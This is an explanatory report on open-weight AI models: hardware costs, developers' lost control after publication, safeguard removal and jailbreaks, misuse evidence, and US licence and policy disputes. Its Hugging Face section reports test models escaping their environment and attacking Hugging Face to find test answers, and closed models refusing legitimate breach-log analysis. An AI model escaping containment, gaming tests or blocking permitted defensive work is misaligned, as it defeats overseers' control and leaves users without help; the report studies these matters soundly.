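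The memory shortage has made Macs with large memory more expensive. TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* (2026) reports that the 512 GB model cost $9,499 in March 2025. Apple withdrew that option a year later, during the shortage, and now sells its successor from $22,299. The extra memory costs about 3.9 times as much per gigabyte as before. Wang and colleagues put server memory at about $3 per gigabyte, or $3,500 for all the memory in their machine. If server memory prices have risen by the same factor as Apple's, that memory now costs about $13,500.

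DRAM prices are unlikely to fall soon. TrendForce's quarterly forecasts for 2027, reported in EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026), add up to a further price rise of 8 to 31% over the year. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, cites industry sources who expect the leading manufacturers to supply 30 to 50% less memory for two or three quarters.

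### Who can run what

GPU rental has also become more expensive. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites data showing that B200 rental prices have risen 120% since January. In late November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the hourly price at $9.52 for a B200 and $10.85 for a B300. The cloud company Nebius has charged $9.50 for a B300 since October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). Older GPUs are much cheaper. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts the H100's transaction price at $2.74 an hour in October and its median advertised price at $3.53.

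The table combines these prices with the speeds above and a few others. The last column is the time needed to generate a million tokens one after another.

| Hardware | Price | Model | Tokens per second for one user | Time for a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC with one consumer GPU, experts on disk | A gaming PC | K2.6 at 2 bits | About 0.9 (calculated) | 13 days |
| PC with a 24 GB GPU and 256 GB of memory | Depends mostly on memory | K2.5 or K2 Thinking at 1.8 bits | 1 to 10 (Unsloth's estimates) | 1 to 12 days |
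| Mac Studio with 512 GB | From $22,299 | K2.6 at 2 or 3 bits | At most 150 (calculated, 2 bits) | At least 2 hours |
| Two server CPUs, 1.15 TB and two RTX 5090s | About $13,500 for memory alone (estimate) | DeepSeek-R1 at 8 bits | 21.5 (Wang and colleagues) | 13 hours |
| Four rented B200s | $38 an hour | K3 at 1.7 bits | 36 (Unsloth) | 8 hours |
| One rented server with eight B300s | $76 to $87 an hour | K3 as released | 111 to 331 (vLLM, on GB300s) | 50 minutes to 2.5 hours |
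| Cluster of 64 rented B300s | $608 to $694 an hour | K3 as released | Perhaps little more than one server, but for many more users | Similar for one user |

The row for the PC with 256 GB is the least certain. Unsloth expects about 10 tokens per second in *Kimi K2.5*, but only 1 or 2 in its guide to K2 Thinking, from nearly the same set-up. Wang and colleagues' server has 24 memory channels, which together read 1,228 GB per second. A typical desktop has two, so with the same memory it would read about 102 GB per second. At 1.8 bits, the active weights are 7.2 GB, which limits the desktop to 14 tokens per second, or somewhat more because the GPU holds part of the model. Ten tokens per second is therefore possible but optimistic.

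The Mac's figure is also an upper limit, found by dividing its memory bandwidth of 1.2 TB per second by the 8 GB of active weights at 2-bit precision. Its actual speed is probably well under half that limit, because the attention weights stay at higher precision and no system reaches its full bandwidth.

### Whether hardware is a barrier to misuse

Few people own a machine that can run K3 well. How much this limits who can misuse it depends mostly on how many tokens the misuse requires.

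Limited hardware is a weak barrier to someone who wants only one answer. A gaming PC that reads K2.6 from disk takes a little over three hours to generate 10,000 tokens, enough for the model's reasoning and its answer in this example. That is too slow for everyday use, but someone who badly wants the answer can leave the computer on overnight.

Hardware is a real obstacle to running a capable agent at home. An agent works through many steps, such as running a program, reading the result and trying again, and can easily go through millions of tokens. At 0.9 tokens per second, a million tokens take 13 days, and the agent also has to read long inputs. The heavy compression that makes home use possible also seems to do the most harm to difficult reasoning and tool use, which agents rely on.

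Instead of running the model at home, someone can rent eight B300s for an eight-hour night for about $600 to $700. At vLLM's fastest speed for one user, the GPUs would generate 9.5 million tokens that night, and considerably more with several agents running at once. Renters control the weights as fully as owners do, so they can use a version without safeguards. The cloud company knows who paid, which gives governments a possible point of control, but it doesn't normally read its customers' prompts.

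Using an inference provider is cheaper still. For K3, Moonshot AI charges $15 per million output tokens and $3 per million input tokens, or $0.30 for input it has already processed. At those prices, an agent that makes 100 requests, each with 1,000 output tokens and 142,000 input tokens, 95% of them already processed, costs less than $8 in total. A careful attacker who rents a server instead pays the extra partly for privacy.

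The hardware barrier therefore stops people with little money and a large task, but not a criminal group or a company that can spend a few hundred dollars. It also applies regardless of intent, so a student who wants to study K3's weights has to pay as much to rent hardware as an attacker does, and is probably less able to afford it.

Smaller models make hardware even less of a barrier. Gemma 4 already runs on a laptop, and the system built by Lin and colleagues runs a 35-billion-weight model in less memory than many phones have. If small models keep improving, ordinary computers will eventually be able to do what requires a rented server today. High memory prices may delay this by leading people to replace their computers later or buy ones with less memory, but they don't affect the computers people already own.

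## Misuse, lost safeguards and defensive uses after publication

A developer that publishes weights loses most of its ability to detect and stop misuse. Honest users benefit from the same loss of control, because nobody can block their work or take the model away. The harm that publication adds depends largely on what people could already do without the model.

### What a developer can no longer do

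The company behind a closed model can monitor its use, ban accounts, correct faults and withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that publishing a model's weights permanently removes these options.

Monitoring lets a company find misuse that nobody has reported. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports that Google caught several hacking groups, some of them state-backed, using its closed Gemini models to research targets and write phishing emails. By contrast, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks needed luck to uncover a Chinese hacker who mainly used DeepSeek. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026), the hacker's own AI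 agent had misconfigured a file server and exposed the whole operation.

A company that finds misuse can act on it. Google disabled assets belonging to two of the groups. Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A ban often only delays users, because they can open another account or switch to another model. But someone who runs downloaded weights doesn't need an account, so the developer can't ban them. Inference providers can still monitor and ban their own customers, though a customer can avoid this by renting GPUs and running the model themselves.

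The publisher of an open-weight model can release a corrected version, but existing copies keep the fault, whereas a correction to a closed model reaches every user at once. The security company Mindgard spent a week getting around the safeguards of Kimi K2.6 and reported the problem to Moonshot AI, which did not reply. Even an immediate fix would have reached only people who used Moonshot AI's own service or chose to download the new files. However, users of an open-weight model can fix some faults without waiting for the developer.

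Withdrawal is the most drastic option. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that the Trump administration used export controls in June 2026 to block distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The administration had heard that someone had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, for Fable's protections on cyber tasks. The government could do this because a single company controlled access to the models. Microsoft could not withdraw WizardLM-2 in the same way, and other companies were still selling access to it two years after Microsoft deleted it.

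These controls don't make closed models safe. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, points out that some of the most disturbing recent incidents involved closed models and that fine-tuning can remove their safety features too. Unlike the publisher of an open-weight model, though, the company behind a closed model can still shut it down after something goes wrong.

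### How easily people remove refusals

Once the weights are public, the only safeguards that go with every copy are those built into the model, mainly its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. The *Financial Times* and the safety group Alice tested how durable these safeguards are in a May 2026 investigation, which The Irish Times republished as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The newspaper used free software to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model then answered dangerous questions that the original had refused. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 helped with requests about a chemical attack and credit card theft.

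The software's creator told the newspaper that people had made more than 3,500 altered models with it and downloaded them 13 million times. These are his own figures, and the second has the usual weaknesses of download counts. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Google called the problem a known challenge for all open models.

Llama 3.3 has 70 billion weights, so the test doesn't show that removing safeguards is this easy for the largest models. *Guardrails Under Test*, a July 2026 article about a benchmark from Tech Against Terrorism, reports that removal is harder on larger models and can make a model less capable. But it cites a successful removal on the much larger Kimi K2. Nobody had publicly established whether the newest models of that class, such as Kimi K3, were harder to alter.

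The benchmark graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, to requests for help with terrorism. Two models deliberately stripped of their safeguards complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Among the other models, Anthropic's closed Claude and the open-weight Falcon3 ranked safest, with the Chinese model MiniMax close behind. An open-weight model can therefore have safeguards about as good as a closed one's, but its users can remove them.

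Many users wouldn't need to do this, because compliance on the same benchmark rose from 17% to 42% when the request gave research as its purpose instead of stating an intention to cause harm. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), similarly found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking. However, it refused none of ten tasks that asked it to develop working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security flaw. CAISI treats these results as a lower bound, because anyone who runs the model can get around its safeguards.

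The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that, besides removing an open-weight model's safeguards, attackers may be able to study the model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. One possible response is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has less dangerous knowledge for an attacker to extract.

### How soon a capability becomes impossible to withdraw

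Withdrawing a closed model achieves less once an equally capable open-weight model exists. The lag between the two releases is therefore a rough measure of how long anyone can control a new capability.

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one index of AI progress. In May 2026, it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 index points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

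AISI tested only cyber skills, in two ways. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a simulated corporate network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

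Other estimates differ. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on five subjects and found it about eight months behind. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) used Artificial Analysis's general index to calculate a lag of 3.4 months for GLM-5.2. A newer estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

| Estimate | Open-weight models | What the tests cover | Lag |
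|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five subjects | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Leading models since January | General ability | 4 months on average |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |

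The shorter estimates may understate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and suggests that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. However, people who run private tests often use outside inference providers, and a provider that serves an open model badly makes the gap look larger than it is.

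Suppose a closed model first offers some dangerous cyber capability in January. With a lag of four to seven months, an open-weight model would match it between May and August. Until then, the closed model's developer or a government can limit who has the capability, and defenders with access can use it to find and fix flaws. After that, withdrawing the closed model mostly leads determined users to switch to the open one. Hardware requirements limit access for somewhat longer, but Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer GPU match the frontier within about a year.

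This calculation is only a rough guide, because progress is uneven. In April 2026, the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI has measured. Adding four to seven months to that date gives August to November 2026, but AISI warned that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. Kimi K3, published in late July, had not repeated them. If Epoch AI counted from GLM-5.3's release in August, that model had only reached the level of the best closed models from January or February.

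A model can also become more dangerous after release, as people fine-tune it and write better tools for it. The lag at release may therefore overstate how much time defenders have.

### The marginal-risk test

A dangerous answer from an open-weight model matters less if the same answer is easy to find with a search engine. The marginal-risk test therefore compares the harm people can do after a release with the harm they could already do using search engines, closed models and earlier open-weight models. One way to write this is:

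added harm = A₁ p₁ D₁ − A₀ p₀ D₀

A is the number of attempts, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D is the average damage a successful attempt causes. The subscript 1 stands for the world with the new model and 0 for the world without it.

Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 attacks a year and 2% succeed, which makes 20 successful attacks. If a new model raises the success rate to 3%, the total rises to 30. If the model also makes attempts so cheap that their number doubles, the total rises to 60. Most tests of models measure something close to the success rate, so they can miss the danger of a model that adds little skill but makes attacks much cheaper.

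The result also depends on the baseline. If each of five open-weight models raises the success rate by one percentage point over the last, a developer that compares its model only with the latest rival will see a minor increase and overlook the five-point total. Closed models are an imperfect baseline too, because people who misuse them risk being detected.

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, it compared the model with three open-weight models and with a version of its closed o3 that doesn't refuse requests (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). The o3 version stands in for the most an attacker could get from a closed model by evading its safeguards, so it is a generous baseline.

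*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with what is already available. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear how much risk open-weight models add to that of closed ones.

### What tests show about cyberattacks and biology

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares Kimi K3's cyberattack capabilities with those of closed and other open-weight models. In AISI's simulated network attack, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the attack once, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

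K3 also scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of exploit development, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. But it did not achieve the most serious result, running code of its choice on the target, on any of the 41 tasks. The best closed models did so on an average of 20 tasks.

K3 therefore advanced the capabilities of open-weight models, but not of AI in general. This is only partly reassuring, because the institutes tested the closed models with some safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't do, but K3's safeguards did not block exploit development or other offensive tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

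Epoch AI's October test of GLM-5.3 is more worrying. Browser developers often publish a security fix in their source code before the update reaches users, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases of Firefox, at about $1,000 each. Skilled people could already do this, but the low price allows many more attempts and gives developers a stronger reason to update users sooner after publishing a fix.

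OpenAI's tests suggest that gpt-oss added little biological risk when it came out. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the larger version scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2, which anyone could already download, did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Gpt-oss passed the marginal-risk test partly because other developers had already published models with similar knowledge.

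More recent open-weight models seem to be close behind closed ones in biology and less cautious. In an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models and refused none of the biology tasks, which had both peaceful and harmful uses (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*). CAISI found that the model answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models did, but didn't check whether the answers were correct.

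Tech Against Terrorism used software to run web searches equivalent to each request, collect what a competent person could find in a similar time, and compare that with the model's answer. Of the 27 models, 15 gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond the search results. Nine gave accurate, usable instructions, including for explosives. The sample included closed models and models with safeguards removed, so these counts don't isolate the effect of publishing weights.

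Building a working biological weapon also requires materials, equipment and practical skill, not just written answers. The tests support concern about open-weight models in biology, but they can't show how many people would succeed in building a weapon because they had such a model.

### Documented harm

The clearest harm from open-weight models involves images rather than text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Offenders can run these models privately, so no provider can see or refuse their requests.

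There is now evidence of real cyberattacks too, though the role of published weights in them is harder to establish. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* describes an FBI alert of 13 November 2026 about ARTEX, an open-source program that lets an AI model run much of an intrusion. Attackers used it to steal personal data on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In another attack, they gained access to the systems of more than 2,250 organisations through customers of a backup service. The program's developer took down the original code in October, but copies continued to spread.

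ARTEX has no model of its own and can connect to closed or open-weight ones. The FBI found that attackers mostly chose DeepSeek's Flash models because they were capable, cheap and showed no visible safeguards when attackers presented the work as security testing. This finding is about ARTEX users in general, so it can't be used to identify the model behind a particular attack.

Many of these attackers probably didn't run the weights themselves. Amazon observed a large campaign that stole keys to other people's AI accounts and used them to pay for further theft. An inference provider could have noticed and stopped this activity. A cheap closed model with weak safeguards might have served these attackers just as well. But because DeepSeek's weights are public, banning attackers from one service would only move them to another.

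The hacker whom Palo Alto Networks discovered had less success with AI. The DeepSeek agent searched for vulnerable systems, chose targets and downloaded exploits that other people had already published. In one session, it found 84 exposed servers, identified one as possibly vulnerable and failed to break in. None of its autonomous attacks succeeded. The hacker also attacked more than 460 systems by hand, and three of those attacks worked. The researchers estimated that the agent had done hundreds of hours of target selection in minutes, so the model mainly sped up the attempts.

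Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI gave practical help, linked to more than 70 deaths. These figures cover AI tools in general, so they don't measure the harm from open-weight models alone.

No biological attack using an open-weight model appears to be on public record. This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Anthropic discovered the suspicious biological work on Claude because it could see how customers used the model, but very probably nobody would find out if someone asked the same questions of a model on their own server.

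### What users gain

Privacy is one of the main reasons to run a model locally. A hospital can use it on patient records, or a company on unreleased code, without sending the data to anyone else. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* gives the example of security teams whose logs and vulnerability reports can't easily leave internal systems. Using an inference provider removes this benefit, because the provider receives the prompts just as the developer of a closed model would. An organisation that runs the model locally has to control access and watch for misuse itself.

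Published weights also benefit independent research. AISI's Model Transparency team needs access to weights for some of its work. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues that researchers shouldn't prefer a closed model just because of its reported performance, since outsiders can't easily verify it. Researchers without their own hardware can use the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States or a similar service in Europe, which give free access to the internal states of widely used open-weight models.

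Open-weight models are also often much cheaper, both for companies testing their own defences and for criminals. AISI estimated that an attempt at its simulated attack, using 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, so these costs aren't for the same result. But on short tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28.

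A closed model can change or disappear because its developer retires it or, as with Fable 5, because a government intervenes. This can disrupt products and long research projects built on the model. An organisation with its own copy of the weights avoids this problem and can repeat an old experiment on the same model.

### How Hugging Face investigated the July attack

In July 2026, an AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's internal systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and moved between several groups of servers over a weekend. The company's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion.

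Staff needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events to find out what the attacker had done. They first tried leading closed models through commercial APIs. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. CBS News identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable.

Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. The model helped the team reconstruct the timeline, identify the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. The work took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attacker's data nor the credentials left the company's systems.

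At the time, nobody at Hugging Face knew which model was behind the attack. According to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026), OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and another model with their safeguards switched off. The models escaped from the test environment and attacked Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. Both were closed models, like those whose safeguards delayed the defenders.

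The case is good evidence that an open-weight model can be useful in an emergency, but it doesn't show that publishing weights was the only way to help. A provider could approve trusted security teams in advance and relax its safeguards for them, although they would still have to send it sensitive data and depend on its service during an attack. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Forlini that open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission". His company's business depends on open models, but the blocked requests were a real obstacle. Hugging Face advised defenders to have a suitable model ready on their own hardware before an incident, and said the case was not an argument against safeguards on closed models.

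The incident prompted a wider dispute over whether open-weight models help defenders more than attackers. Nvidia and its allies argued that defenders need models they can inspect and run themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that open models could favour attackers where attacking is much easier than defending. The answer probably depends on the defender's resources. Hugging Face had its own servers and a skilled security team, so it could start using GLM-5.2 within hours. A small hospital without either would gain much less from the same model, but an attacker could still use it against the hospital.

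## What licences and governments can reach after publication

A developer can attach legal terms to published weights, and governments can regulate the people and companies that use them. Both kinds of rules are much easier to enforce against a company that sells access to a model than against someone who has a private copy.

### Why a developer can't take back an Apache licence

Mistral and xAI released their torrents under Apache 2.0, which gives every recipient a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" right to copy, change and redistribute the work. Anyone who passes on a copy only has to include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark any files they have changed. A separate permission to use the developer's patents ends if the user files a patent lawsuit over the work, but the copyright permission continues.

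Each recipient gets rights under the licence directly from the developer, so a copy from a third-party mirror is as lawful as one from the official page. The developer can choose stricter terms for its next model but can't apply them to copies of the old one.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. That licence doesn't explicitly say its permissions are irrevocable, but a court would probably hesitate to let a developer withdraw a permission that thousands of people had relied on.

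These licences limit only what the developer can do. A government with the power to ban a use of the model can do so even if the licence allows that use.

### The Kimi K3 licence

Moonshot AI attached stricter terms to Kimi K3. According to Webster and Xu in *Kimi's Tightrope*, a company that sells access to K3 and has more than $20 million in yearly revenue needs a separate agreement with Moonshot AI. They call the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. A company that runs K3 only for its own staff needs no agreement and pays nothing.

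Earlier Kimi licences required large providers to display the model's name but let them keep all the revenue. Moonshot AI lacks the computing capacity to serve everyone itself, and had to pause new sign-ups after K3's launch. Under the new licence, other companies can supply the capacity while Moonshot AI probably takes a share of what they earn.

It is unclear how firmly these terms bind a provider, partly because nobody knows whether copyright protects weights. A provider that downloaded K3 from a mirror could also argue that it never accepted the licence. But a large cloud company has little reason to risk a lawsuit over one of the many models it sells.

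Webster and Xu argue that the new contracts give governments a business relationship to regulate. Previously, an American provider could download a Kimi model and sell access to it without dealing with Moonshot AI. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that courts might not let the government prohibit this, because US sanctions law exempts "information" and a download may qualify. A provider that signs a contract with Moonshot AI is clearly doing business with a Chinese company, and the government has much firmer powers to stop such dealings.

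This account is convincing for large providers, but it leaves out everyone who doesn't need the contract, including smaller sellers and companies that run K3 internally. A ban on the contracts might not stop every large provider either. A less cautious one might keep selling access without paying, in breach of the licence, and wait to see whether a sanctioned Chinese company would sue in an American court. Established companies probably wouldn't try this.

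### The dispute of July 2026

American officials had discussed restricting Chinese open-weight models long before K3. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), they considered four measures in 2025:

- The Commerce Department could put Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that Americans can't supply with controlled goods or technology without a licence.
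- Security agencies could publish a warning to discourage companies from using the models.
- The president could order American hosts of Chinese models to guarantee their security and accept liability for breaches.
- The Commerce Department could use its powers over technology supply chains.

Officials who feared that regulation would hold back innovation blocked all four. By July 2026, some of them had left the White House.

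Moonshot AI launched K3 on 16 July through its own service and promised to publish the weights on 27 July. An article in Lawfare notes that K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and first on Frontend Code Arena, which compares how well models build web pages. Opponents of the release had eleven days' notice, but the US government couldn't simply order a Chinese company not to publish.

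Stan (2026), in *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, reports that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot AI in a post on X on 22 July of acquiring servers with NVIDIA's restricted GB300 chips and using others in Thailand. Stan adds that NVIDIA's chief executive disagreed. Acquiring the servers would be the more serious breach. The law on using chips remotely in another country was unsettled until the government issued a new rule in November.

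Kratsios also accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5, which means training its own model on Fable's answers. Moonshot AI denied distilling K3 from any other model. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* quotes Lambert's view that Fable probably came out too late to influence K3. The dates support him, since Fable was available for only a few days in June and again from 1 July, about two weeks before K3's launch. That doesn't rule out distillation from older American models. PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* reports that Anthropic had already accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude.

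In the same period, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against foreign companies that steal from American ones, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers*. Semafor's technology editor replied that governments "can't stop software at the border" and should improve their defences.

The technology industry mostly opposed a ban. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters on 23 July that he did not support one, according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). The next day, a group including NVIDIA, Microsoft and Meta published a letter against premature restrictions. The signatories accepted that developers lose control of published weights but argued that this didn't justify a ban, the Chinese state agency Xinhua reported in *Tech companies, organizations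 urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). They said the government should use targeted legal measures against unlawful distillation.

The letter had 32 signatories on 24 July. eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests* (2026) reported more than 50 on 28 July, and PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* reported 77 at about the same time. Just Security counted 179 around the beginning of August, and Lawfare reported more than 230 by 3 September. Many of these companies sell chips, cloud services or products that benefit from free models, so the count is evidence of how much business depends on open weights but little evidence of their safety.

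Moonshot AI published K3's weights on 27 July as planned. The same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why his company had not signed. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) quotes him calling models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Anthropic asked for three measures instead of a ban: keeping powerful chips from authoritarian governments, stopping large-scale distillation, and testing all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for safety.

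Just Security objects that the government could use unproven claims of distillation to exclude Chinese models but not American or European ones. It argues that a company alleging intellectual property theft should go to the US International Trade Commission, which can bar infringing products from the American market. Anthropic would gain from weaker Chinese competitors, but its proposal for safety tests is harder to dismiss as self-interest because the tests would apply to its own models too.

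### What the US government has done since

The measures since July have been narrower than a ban. An American programme for testing advanced models, announced in August, apparently excludes open-weight ones. MacCarthy agrees with the industry that a ban would be a terrible idea, but argues that this doesn't justify exempting open-weight models from requirements to reduce risk.

Congress advanced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act on 1 September, but it doesn't appear to have become law. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes its aims as promoting American open models and publicising the risks of Chinese ones. Global Times' *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, an editorial from Chinese state media, criticises the bill for requiring public warnings only about models from foreign adversaries. Even by this account,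 the bill would not forbid anyone to download or run those models.

On 19 October, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities over the alleged theft of trade secrets about Google's AI. According to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026), this was the first time a law protecting American intellectual property had been used against Chinese organisations. A week later, China's commerce ministry proposed rules that would let it restrict trade and investment by foreign companies it finds to have stolen Chinese trade secrets.

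By early December, a month after the K3.1 Pro weights came out, there was still no sign of a general American ban on Chinese open-weight models.

### Which legal tools reach which copies

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that advises the president, recommended that the government monitor open-weight models without restricting them yet. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. That finding is now mainly of historical interest because it predates DeepSeek-R1 and every Kimi model with published weights.

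A government's options for acting against a published model depend on who holds the copy. The table shows how much each tool could probably do.

| Tool | Private copy | Repository | Inference provider | Cloud that rents out GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on weights | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, though controls on chips can reach it |
| Sanctions on the developer | Very little | End the developer's own account, but perhaps not remove other people's copies | A lot if the provider needs a contract with the developer | A lot only if the developer is a customer |
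| Rules on foreign technology | Very little | Uncertain | A lot if the provider needs a contract with the developer | Uncertain |
| Procurement ban | Stop use by agencies and some contractors | Nothing | Stop sales to agencies | Stop use under government contracts |
| Liability for hosts | Nothing | A lot if the law covers file hosting | A lot | Depends on whether renting out a server counts as hosting a model |

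**Export controls.** In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration introduced export controls on the weights of advanced closed models, but *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that these excluded published weights. According to National Law Review, exporting the controlled weights to any country required a licence, which officials would normally refuse outside a short list of allied countries. The controls also covered weights trained abroad in data centres built around American AI chips.

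The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when a new rule removed most of it, including the controls on weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the change. BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls.

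According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a separate, older exclusion still keeps software that has already been widely disseminated outside the export regulations. A developer that posts weights for anyone to download and share therefore takes them out of the controls. A gated release that forbids users to pass the files on might not qualify. To control ordinary open-weight models, the government would have to act before publication or change the exclusion.

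Export controls are also poorly suited to Chinese models, because an American who downloads K3 is importing it. Even the Entity List mainly restricts what Americans can send to a listed company, and someone who downloads K3 from a mirror sends nothing to Moonshot AI. A listing would probably still deter many companies from using its models, which is why Axios' source thought it would effectively cut off American access. That would hurt American users too, as Lawfare notes, because many US companies now rely on Chinese models. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, has acknowledged building a product on a Moonshot AI model, for example.

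**Sanctions.** The Treasury can prohibit Americans from doing business with a foreign company. The Berman Amendment to its main sanctions law exempts "informational materials" such as books and films. If weights count as information, an American could probably download a sanctioned company's model lawfully. No court appears to have decided this.

The exception is less likely to protect services provided to the developer. For example, Hugging Face hosts Moonshot AI's official account and might have to close it if the Treasury sanctioned Moonshot AI. Hosting copies of K3 uploaded by other people would raise a different question, because it doesn't involve Moonshot AI.

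**Rules on foreign technology.** The Commerce Department can also block transactions in information technology from countries the government regards as adversaries, but it has rarely used this power. In the clearest precedent, it banned sales of software from the Russian security company Kaspersky in 2024 and stopped updates to existing customers. The government urged people to switch products but didn't penalise individuals who kept using Kaspersky's.

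The ban still made Kaspersky's software much less useful, because antivirus software quickly becomes outdated without updates. An AI model doesn't need updates to keep working, so a similar ban would have far less effect on people who already had K3. The legal definition of a transaction includes "use", so the government could also try to prohibit using the model. It would then face Harrell's argument about information, and would have to find the users.

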